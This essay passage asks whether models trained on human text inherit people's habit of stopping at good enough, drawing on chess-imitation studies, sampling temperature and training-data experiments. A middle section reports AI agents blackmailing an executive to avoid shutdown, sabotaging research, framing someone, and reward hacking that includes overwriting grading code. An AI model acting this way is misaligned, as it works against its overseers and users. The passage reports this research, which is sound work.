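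### Chess, where nobody chooses what to write down

Online chess servers record every move of every game, so this second problem is much smaller when researchers study imitation in chess. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained a program called Maia to predict the move a person would play rather than the winning move. They trained nine versions, each on games by players in a narrow rating band, and each version predicted best for players near its own band.

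Limiting how far Stockfish, a leading chess program, looked ahead didn't make it play like weak players. The strongest version of Stockfish was generally the best at predicting the moves of even fairly weak players, though it plays far better than they do. Human limits apparently affect chess play differently than a shorter search does.

Maia-2, the successor to the first Maia, is a single model that takes the players' ratings as part of its input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. It picks the move the person played 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2. A perfect score isn't possible because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. A good predictor therefore has to spread its probability over several moves.

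Maia-3's training data illustrates both kinds of selection. Most games on lichess.org involve players of middling skill, so Monroe and colleagues resampled them to make every skill level appear equally often. The resampled data badly misrepresents who plays chess, but this should do little harm because the model receives both players' ratings and can predict moves according to skill.

The developers also discarded moves that players made with less than 30 seconds left on their clocks, because such moves are noisier. The model doesn't receive clock times as input, and it learns only from moves people made when they had time to think. Players with ten seconds left presumably take the first playable move most often, so this filter, though sensible, may have removed a good deal of satisficing.

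### How temperature changes the mixture

Most programs that generate text can adjust the model's probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, so a 60/40 split becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or 69/31 after rescaling. As T approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time. Temperatures above 1 make the split more even, so 60/40 becomes 57/43 at T = 1.5.

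Low temperature therefore favors whatever is common in the context. If most people in the text settle for good enough, a model at low temperature could be more moderate than the people who wrote it. But in the earlier invented example, searches for the best made up 5 percent of choices and, because of reporting bias, 51 percent of written accounts. At a temperature near zero, a model that chose directly between the two kinds of account would almost always write about a search for the best.

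Temperature also acts on tokens rather than kinds of behavior, so a program run at low temperature may not do what most authors did. Suppose 60 percent of authors settle but split evenly among three ways of saying so, each with a different first word, while the other 40 percent keep searching and all write "Next". The program will keep searching too, because "Next" is the most likely token.

Lowering the sampling temperature, T, especially affects when a search stops, and can make it longer without any change in what people want. If people have a 10 percent chance of giving up at each step, they take 10 steps on average. At T = 0.5, the chance of giving up falls to 1.2 percent and the average search lasts 82 steps. Near T = 0, the search practically never ends, because continuing is more common than giving up at every step.

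Some decisions to stop are easier to predict than others. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games, including resignations. They counted Allie as resigning only if it gave resignation a higher probability than any legal move and also predicted a loss. By that test, Allie resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the person had resigned, and in 0.1 percent of the others. People tend to resign at recognizable moments, so a model can still reproduce the habit when sampled at low temperature. Someone who stops comparing kettles because they are tired of looking may do so at a much less recognizable moment.

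Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily restore variety that later training has removed. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions from an American opinion survey. In one task, the models answered as individual participants, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, the models estimated the percentages directly.

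Base models were better at the first task in every comparison, while post-trained models were generally better at the second. The post-trained models' individual answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording, even at a temperature of 1.5. Post-trained models also roughly doubled the real differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their actual size.

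A model can thus encode roughly how people's answers are spread and still produce a much narrower spread in its own answers. The base models weren't especially accurate either. They beat the assumption that every answer is equally common in only 11 of 21 comparisons, on a measure that gives no credit for near misses. These answers were opinions about the economy, so they are only indirect evidence about how long people keep looking for a flat.

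### Outplaying the players

Low temperature can also make a model better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models on only the written moves and results of lichess games by players rated up to a fixed limit. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain this as something like a vote. Different weak players blunder in different ways, but many find the good move, so it is often the most common one. At a temperature of 1, the model still makes the blunders as often as the players did. They prove that an ideal predictor can't beat the best of its sources at that temperature if every source is equally likely to have supplied the data for each position. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 improved the chance of winning by only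 about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few critical positions.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Those players' moves varied less, which probably left fewer errors for a vote to remove. The researchers also say that their result is about removing errors and gives no evidence that a model can find ideas no human expert could.

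Abreu and colleagues have extended *Transcendence* to other ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them and were wrong about the rest. With 100 experts who each got 20 percent of the facts right, a model at temperature 0 answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

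They also showed that a model can benefit when experts write mostly about what they know. This is selection of the first kind, and it helps with facts, since the people who usually write about maritime law are the best people to answer questions about it. It is more of a problem for conduct, because the people who write most about kettles know a lot about them but have probably also spent an unusually long time choosing one. A model that learns about kettles from enthusiasts may pick up their standards along with their knowledge.

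None of these models needed a more ambitious goal than its sources had in order to outperform them. A vote cancels out individual differences and keeps what people share. If nearly everyone stops looking for a better option at about the same point, a model can become much more accurate than any of them and still stop there.

### Predictors and actresses

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that models like GPT are predictors rather than imitators, and that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. For example, the web probably contains a page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. Its author picked two primes and multiplied them. A predictor reads the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what follows, which is far harder.

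Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, while the predictor has to guess the result. A speaker makes a slip without any effort, but predicting which slip she will make requires knowing her well. Yudkowsky concluded that training on human text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. He also thought it would be surprising if a system that solved this harder problem ended up thinking the way people do.

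The first conclusion seems right, and it refutes the idea that a model can't surpass the people it learns from. The second is weaker. Critics answered that human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, another task with no ceiling at human intelligence. They added that we can infer little about what a particular system learns from what its training task would reward in principle. Yudkowsky replied that he was arguing against the supposed ceiling.

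Yudkowsky used an actress to illustrate the difference between predicting someone and being like them. If she studies you well enough to play you, she will make your mistakes on stage, but that doesn't make her as error-prone as you. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, extends the analogy to character. An actress who learns to play every drunk in a bar doesn't get drunk by doing so, and a model that predicts friendly people needn't be friendly. By the same reasoning, a model could play a contented shopkeeper perfectly without being contented.

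In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far of the idea about mistakes, though in chess rather than language. They gave Maia-2 the same positions at different ratings and selected more than a million in which it blundered at a low rating but found the best move at a high one. They then tested whether its internal activity still represented 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen. Simple classifiers identified these concepts from that activity with about 96 percent accuracy, which barely changed with the rating.

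Retraining only the last layer of Maia-2, which turns the model's internal activity into a choice of move, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Training the new layer only on the model's high-rated states raised it to 80.0 percent. The model's internal activity evidently contained the information needed for a good move even when Maia-2 played badly.

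So a model can perform below its ability without losing the ability, as the actress does. But the concept tests alone don't show that the model has more knowledge than the person it is imitating, because a weak human player also knows what a threat to the queen is and still overlooks one. Jiao and colleagues say they haven't shown that language models work this way, or that weak play involves deliberate concealment. Still, the experiment shows that changing a small part of a model can change its behavior a great deal, which is a reason to doubt that later training will leave learned moderation in place.

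The analogy of an actress playing a shopkeeper is less useful for predicting what a model will do. A real actress had wishes of her own before she took the part, and she returns to her own life after the show. The analogy assumes that a predictor has something comparable. During the play, she does what the shopkeeper would do. A better predictor of shopkeepers would more closely match the point at which they stop seeking more, and a sudden bid for world power would be a bad prediction of a shopkeeper's behavior. This is most reassuring where the context resembles the training text, and less so in situations no shopkeeper has written about.

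*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between two invented characters, offers modular arithmetic as a counterexample to the barroom analogy, in which predicting drunken talk doesn't make you drunk. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 makes 2. A system that reliably gets new sums of this kind right is doing arithmetic, even though the analogy's reasoning seems to imply that it is not.

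Imitating a satisficer seems more like imitating someone doing arithmetic than imitating someone who is drunk. Satisficing is a procedure, so a predictor can carry it out, whereas getting drunk takes alcohol. If a program goes through a list of real flats and books the first adequate one, it has booked that flat even if it was playing a part. It could also have reached the same choice by scoring every flat and then working out which one a satisficer would have taken. That difference would matter if someone later changed what the program does with the scores.

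In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an alternative to the view of a model as an actress with hidden wishes. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users are in effect dealing with that character. If this is right, how moderate the behavior in the corpus is on average matters less than which character developers select and whether that character stops when a result is good enough. The researchers leave open how character-like models will remain as developers use more reinforcement learning.

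### Copying the stopping point or the rule

Even a model that imitates people faithfully could learn different things from the same text. Suppose a corpus describes the maximizers from the earlier search example, who stopped at $5.55 when checking each option cost $1, at $10.10 when it cost 32 cents, and at $14.76 when it cost 10 cents. A model could learn three typical stopping points, or it could learn how the stopping point depends on the cost, which would let it predict the cases in between.

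When checking costs a cent, nothing leads the first model much beyond $15, while the second would continue to about $24. Up to that point, the second is the better predictor. In this example, the model that better captures people's behavior becomes less moderate when search gets cheap. If those people had been satisficers, learning their rule would have kept the model at their standard.

It is also unclear whose limits on time and energy the model would apply. A model continuing a story about a tired woman viewing flats should have her stop when she would stop, because her fatigue doesn't depend on how fast the model runs. An agent searching on a user's behalf may not share these limits. Its context describes a searcher that doesn't tire, and until recently hardly anyone had written about how such a searcher behaves. The model's behavior then depends on how it generalizes, which the frequencies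 in the text don't determine.

Allie comes close to testing this, because it learned how long people think as well as what they play. Its predicted thinking times correlated with real ones at 0.697. But all its training games were blitz, in which a player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues left slower games to future work. Their results don't show whether Allie, given an hour, would take longer over its moves, as people do, or keep moving after a few seconds.

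One version of Allie looked ahead before moving. To decide how many lines to explore, it predicted how long a human would think and multiplied that time by a constant. Against opponents rated around 2500, this version performed at 2528, compared with 2136 for a version that didn't look ahead. The predicted thinking times determined which positions got more search, but the researchers chose the constant. If they had made it a thousand times larger, Allie would still search most where it predicted people would think longest, but it would explore a thousand times as many lines.

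## Experiments that change the training text

The most direct way to test how a skewed corpus affects a model is to change the text, retrain the model and compare its behavior. Researchers have done this several times since 2025, mostly by changing the training text about AI systems.

### Blackmail in a test scenario

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from many developers sometimes took drastic action in invented workplace scenarios. In the best-known scenario, which tests respect for norms, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut the agent down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time.

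Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary from May 2026, gives two hypotheses about where the behavior came from. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, or the pretrained model might already have had it and post-training failed to discourage it. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), splits the first hypothesis in two. The fault could lie in the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless, or in the training meant to make it more capable.

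Anthropic now thinks the pretrained model was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in situations this training didn't cover, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story would do.

In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when it was called Claude and even more often under other names. Safety training had apparently tied good behavior partly to the Claude character. The company also ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model. Misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off, so this training didn't seem to be causing the problem, but it wasn't fixing it either. When the researchers improved a model by training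 it on new documents before reinforcement learning, the improvement lasted.

These results are evidence against a fault in the alignment training. They are weaker evidence about the training for coding and other skills, because the reinforcement learning in these runs covered only tasks aimed at harmlessness. If training to pass coding tests had given Claude 4 a bad habit, these runs would probably not have shown it.

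### What Anthropic added

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about the constitution and about AIs that follow it, in the style of ordinary web text such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. They combined these with stories about admirable AIs, trained a base model on the mixture, and then gave the model generic chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Many of the stories simply showed an AI having a difficult conversation with a user, and the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

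Other experiments changed post-training, using chat transcripts. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model passed up a chance to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. Average misbehavior across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged ethical deliberation, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the model still declined to misbehave but also discussed its values and reasons. Training on them reduced the rate to 3 percent.

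In the most efficient transcripts, a user rather than the AI faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. For example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the grid without human approval. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations brought misbehavior down to about 1 percent. Matching that with transcripts resembling the tests took about 85 million tokens. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

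Training on three million tokens, about as much text as 25 novels, nearly eliminated this behavior in the tests. That counts against premise 4, that later training leaves pretrained habits in place. Post-training could presumably add or remove a habit of settling for good enough with as little text.

The results also suggest that a model learns more from a decision when the text gives the reasons for it. If that holds for satisficing, a model would learn more from a renter's explanation of why she stopped looking than from a sentence like "we took the second place we saw".

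Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. The news site Silicon Canals points out that the company's footnotes qualify this claim. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate just above zero, and later models may have read about the test during pretraining. Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test.

### Whether fiction caused the blackmail

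Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. Anthropic was less cautious on social media, where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

The experiments show that adding good stories helps, but they don't show that bad stories caused the behavior. The forum post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* makes a similar objection ("hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misbehaving AI helps bring it into existence). In the discussion below the post, its author offers two other explanations that fit the results. The model may have learned from stories of people blackmailing people and played the part of a disgruntled employee in a plot full of hints that blackmail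 was coming. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and blackmail looked like a way to get some. In either case, training on many good stories could have outweighed the original cause.

A defender of Anthropic replied that what caused the behavior and what best fixes it are separate questions. On this view, the experiments show that pretraining can affect behavior even after post-training, so they make the company's explanation plausible but don't prove it. That seems right. The name test can't prove the explanation either, because a model that has stopped playing Claude could be imitating a rebellious robot or a desperate employee.

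The answer matters for the satisficing argument. If the model was imitating human blackmailers, a selective record of human conduct has already shaped how an AI agent behaves. If it was imitating fictional AIs, the ordinary people in the corpus may have little influence on an AI assistant, however moderate they are.

Stories can also affect a model without any training. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that many models did worse on multiple-choice questions about morality when the prompt included negative narratives, though strongly aligned models stayed fairly stable.

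### Removing and adding text about AI

To find out whether text about AI contributes to bad behavior, researchers have to train a model without that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality material.

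The researchers trained one model without documents that matched a blocklist, which covered general discussion of AI as well as evil machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3 percent of the main training data. They trained two other models on all the ordinary text plus about 1 percent more in synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

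Each test question offered a good action and a bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions, and the researchers held out a second set to see whether the effects would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column is for the first set after post-training, with a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

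| Training text | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text about AI from the training data lowered the rate at which the model chose the bad action, so ordinary text about AI apparently does some harm. But the blocklist removed fiction, news and safety research together, so the result doesn't show that fiction was responsible. The model trained on almost no text about AI still chose the bad action 31 percent of the time.

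The baseline is also hard to interpret, because a model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, since Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to pick an option based on its position. Part of its 45 percent may therefore reflect confusion rather than an expectation that AIs misbehave.

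Confusion can't explain the larger effects. Adding good documents cut the rate to 9 percent. When the researchers added bad documents only during an extra billion tokens of training at the end, the rate rose to 74 percent.

These documents mostly describe what AIs do, and training on them changed which actions the models chose. This is evidence that behavior described in training text can affect a model's own choices, a step missing from premise 3. So far, the evidence covers only descriptions of AIs and choices on a multiple-choice test.

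Good documents still made a large difference after post-training on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When Tice and colleagues added bad documents only at the end of training, the model was still worse after post-training, at 43 percent. But when the bad documents were present throughout, the post-trained model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. A corpus full of ruthless characters therefore wouldn't necessarily produce a more ruthless assistant.

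Unlike Anthropic, Tice and colleagues got poor results from fiction. They tried public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These had much less effect than the documents written about high-stakes situations. The AI often wasn't the main character, and much of the text was plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories narrated an AI's reasons for acting, and its models were far more capable, so either difference could explain the conflicting results.

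In another set of stories, the virtuous character was an entity named by a special marker. The base model trained on these stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text when the prompt identified it as that entity. Describing a character may therefore mainly affect how a model plays that character. If so, text about contented shopkeepers could change how a model plays shopkeepers without changing how it behaves as an assistant.

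People are also selective in what they write about AI, and they have little reason to write about a chatbot that correctly converts ounces to grams. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that actual examples of chatbots in training text overwhelmingly show them behaving well, while expert discussion tends to emphasize how easily people can make them misbehave. Writing about future superintelligent AI focuses on the risks.

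### Documents about a maximizer

One Anthropic experiment deals more directly with maximizing. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Claude. One set described Claude as driven to maximize reward and prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. The other described it as following the user's intent and never reward hacking. Neither set contained demonstrations.

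The researchers then gave models tasks with an incentive to cheat. In one, a model had to list likely political donors and was told that only the number of people listed and their wealth would count, so it could pad the list with rich people who had no interest in donating. In the largest model, the first set of documents raised reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. Explicit reasoning about reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent after the first set. It also rose to 2.2 percent after the second, probably because some of those documents said that following the user's intent was the best way to maximize reward.

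Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's answers, but weaker effects sometimes remained. Hu and colleagues also gave models post-training that left very little reward-seeking, then applied reinforcement learning in a setting that encouraged cheating. Models previously trained on text about a reward-maximizing Claude then sought reward substantially more often than the others. Training text can apparently influence what a model learns later, even after its effect on current behavior has mostly disappeared.

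Even so, a model could both reward hack and satisfice, by cheating to reach a modest passing grade and then stopping. It could also do neither, by honestly improving its answer forever.

Adding documents to the training text doesn't always have the intended effect. Models that learn to cheat on narrow tasks sometimes start behaving badly in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by training a 70-billion-weight Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws. The training did not stop the wider misbehavior. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent a similar spread with their good documents.

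### Tracing a habit to its source

Swapping instruction data between models is a cleaner way to trace the source of a habit than adding documents. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained two pretrained models, each on both its own set of instruction examples and the other's. If a habit comes from the instruction data, models that share those data should behave similarly, whatever their pretraining. Across 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment that people make), the pretrained model mattered more, though instruction data had some effect.

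That is some evidence that habits from pretraining can survive, but not that they are hard to change. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training an open model toward chosen levels of risk tolerance, after which its choices closely matched those levels. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that post-training on multiple-choice questions about financial and other risks could also shift models' preferences. Both studies trained models directly on choices, so they don't show what a model would learn about risk from novels or news.

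Developers can also filter post-training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had AI systems predict which examples would make a model misbehave. Removing the flagged examples improved models' multiple-choice answers in most cases, though the benefit in open conversation was unclear. The same approach could in principle identify examples that teach a model never to stop improving its work.

### Changing what models read about people

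Few researchers have varied the human text. The closest attempt is Wang, Zhuang and Liu's *Experiences Build Characters* (2026). They further trained 11 copies of Llama-3-8B on different mixtures of text, each about 69 million tokens. One copy was trained on classic literature, another on court opinions, and another on the Enron emails together with technical forums. They then gave each model a 1,000-question personality test.

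Conscientiousness, which covers being organized, reliable and goal-oriented, is the trait closest to persistence. On a five-point scale, the original model scored 3.25, the one trained on literature 3.19 and the one trained on emails and forums 3.22. The models with the lowest score (2.93) and the highest (3.46) were both trained on Wikipedia, one in combination with literature and the other with medical papers.

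These scores are weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that training on different texts gives models different characters. Random answers on a five-point scale would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's averages on the five traits ran from 3.07 to 3.33, with standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44. It may have been answering more or less at random, and if so, the small differences between models show little about character. The researchers didn't test whether any of the models took risks, gave up or kept searching.

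Other comparisons measured language or skills. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared a BERT model trained only on Wikipedia with one trained on Wikipedia and the romance-heavy BookCorpus. Adding fiction improved predictions of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) trained each small model on one of two corpora, using the same procedure, and found that the models' strengths differed by corpus.

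Training text may also shape a model's apparent attitude to risk without describing anyone's attitude. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a tiny language model only on a million sums of the kind used to calculate a gamble's value. They used the model's internal activity to predict which gambles people chose. On the largest set of gambles, the predictions accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in people's choices when the sums used realistic probabilities and amounts, and 69.3 percent when every value was equally common. Predictions from an untrained copy of the model accounted for 21 percent.

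Most of the improvement thus came from learning arithmetic, and realistic frequencies added little. Zhu and colleagues used the model to predict people's choices, so they didn't show that the model itself would choose as people do. But their result is a reason not to assume that a model that handles risk as people do must have learned this from stories about cautious people.

### An experiment on stopping

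These experiments show that selected text can change how a model behaves, but the behavior was mostly norm-breaking and the text was mostly about AI. None of the studies measured when a model stops looking for a better option. An assistant that would never blackmail anyone would pass all of Anthropic's tests even if it checked 400 flights to save its user a dollar.

A direct test could use their methods. Researchers could write two sets of documents that differ only in how the human characters search. The characters would take the first adequate option in one set and look for the best in the other. The researchers could train a copy of the same base model on each set, then vary how much work it takes to check an option as both copies search real lists. A second pair of sets, with AIs as the characters, would show whether a model learns more about when to stop searching from people or from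 AIs.

These experiments needn't be expensive. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch. Some of the largest effects they found came from documents added in the last billion tokens of training, so researchers could start from an existing base model and spend much less.

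## How models' choices compare with people's

Researchers can test whether a model chooses as people do by giving it choices that psychologists have already put to thousands of people and comparing the answers. This requires no retraining. If text recorded ordinary choices faithfully, the answers should largely agree.

Many of these tests use gambles, and researchers often compare both people and models with a "rational" chooser. It is easy to confuse "rational" with "risk-neutral" or "maximizing."

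A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so a 50 percent chance of $12 has an expected value of $6. A risk-neutral person prefers it to a sure $5. Someone who values money by its square root takes the $5, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √12 is about 1.73. Economists can call both rational, since each consistently picks the option with the higher expected utility.

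Picking one of two options doesn't show that a person or a model has unlimited ambition, because the task ends with that choice. Someone trying to reach a fixed amount can even look reckless. A traveler who needs $10 for the last bus home should prefer a 40 percent chance of $10 to a sure $5, although the gamble's expected value is only $4. A model that always picks the higher expected value chooses differently from most people, but its choices don't show whether it would stop seeking more once it had a certain amount.

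### Thousands of small gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws on a dataset of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers used 9,831 of the problems, excluding those that hid the probabilities or gave no feedback.

All five models tested were post-trained. In the main task, a model received the payoffs and probabilities of two gambling machines and predicted which one a person would choose. Some prompts called for an immediate answer, others for step-by-step reasoning first. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with people's actual choices and with the option that had the higher expected value, where 1 is perfect agreement.

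| Model | People, immediate answer | People, after reasoning | Expected value, immediate answer | Expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned before predicting those choices, its predictions correlated with expected value almost twice as strongly. Predictions made without reasoning first were noisier. For GPT-4 Turbo, the best fit to these was a mixture in which it usually weighed the probabilities sensibly and sometimes ignored them.

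Reasoning slightly raised every correlation between the models' choices and people's, so it didn't make the models worse at telling which gambles people like. But it removed variety from their answers. In a trial on 1,000 decisions, the models gave the same answer every time after reasoning, whereas people often split. The average squared error against people's choices rose for three of the four models tested both with and without reasoning.

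When the researchers asked models to choose for themselves, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o again came close to expected value after reasoning, with correlations of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict which machine a monkey would choose. After reasoning, its predictions correlated with human choices at 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompt described men and women of various ages. The model could evidently predict less calculating choices, but didn't do so when asked about people.

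### What people believe about other people

In a second experiment, the models had to infer what people like from what they choose. Psychologists had earlier asked people to rank 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, such as black candy. For example, taking a single black candy over a bag of four other colors is strong evidence of liking black candy, but taking the only bag on offer is no evidence.

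The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers built rankings from the results. GPT-4o's ranking after reasoning correlated with people's at 0.97. Both rankings were very close to one derived by assuming that choosers are rational. GPT-4o therefore matched people's beliefs about choosers (0.97) much better than it matched what people did with gambles (0.61).

Part of that gap comes from differences between the tasks. The candy problem nearly has a right answer, so a person and a model could agree just because both found it. A version with electric shocks instead of candy is more informative, because people's rankings differed more from the rational ones. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.87 and with the closest rational ranking at 0.74, so they departed from the rational ranking in some of the same ways people's did.

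Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were. The models erred in the same direction. Liu and colleagues did not compare the models with people directly by asking people to predict others' choices in the same gambles.

One would expect this pattern from a record made of descriptions. Hardly anyone writes down a choice between two small gambles, which is an example of reporting bias. People write a great deal about why somebody chose something, and they usually give a sensible reason. Liu and colleagues add that editing removes mistakes and fallacies from published text, which could leave models with an inaccurate picture of how people behave. A model trained on such writing would learn how people make sense of one another, and might then predict that people choose more sensibly than they do.

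A simpler explanation is that the models took the prompt literally. In it, the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which a literal reader would do by calculating expected value. The monkey result suggests that this wording doesn't fully explain the models' choices, since the researchers apparently changed only who was choosing. Reasoning step by step may also lead models to treat the question as a textbook arithmetic exercise. And post-training, which all five models had undergone, tends to reward correct answers.

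### The same tests on base models

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each answer, without letting it reason first. On 1,001 choices between lotteries, the post-trained model predicted people's choices better in about 2.2 times as many pairs as the base model did. If post-training were the main cause, the base models should have predicted better.

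Post-training doesn't seem to have overwritten accurate knowledge of how people gamble, since the base models, which are closest to the text, were less accurate. This supports the view that ordinary text records such choices poorly. But expected value also predicts people's gambles fairly well, and post-trained models may be better at calculating it.

Games with several rounds gave the opposite result. Shapira and colleagues used 10,050 decisions by people who were bargaining, negotiating a price, judging a seller's honesty or playing repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Base models predicted these decisions better than post-trained models in 213 of 235 comparisons. Their advantage was absent in the first round and appeared as the players built up a history with each other. Telling the post-trained models to predict what a human would do, or to play a selfish character, didn't eliminate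 the difference.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions toward behavior that people approve of. Another possible reason for the base models' success is that text holds a better record of how people treat an opponent than of how they choose between lotteries, since people often haggle and retaliate in writing.

The broadest comparison is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It tested three families of open models on transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, containing nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Post-trained models almost always predicted the responses less well than their base versions. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2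 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

Post-trained models give less varied answers, but that can't fully explain why they predict people's choices less well, because their single most likely answer was also right less often. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt barely changed how well any model predicted that person's choices. This matters for the idea that models use context to infer what kind of author to imitate. These details may be poor clues to how a person chooses, or the models may be unable to use them.

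### Human-like tastes and rational beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that more capable models are not more rational in every respect. They asked 12 post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as how much to infer from a small sample.

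One preference question, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two versions. In the first, you have been given $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have been given $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure amount in the first and the gamble in the second.

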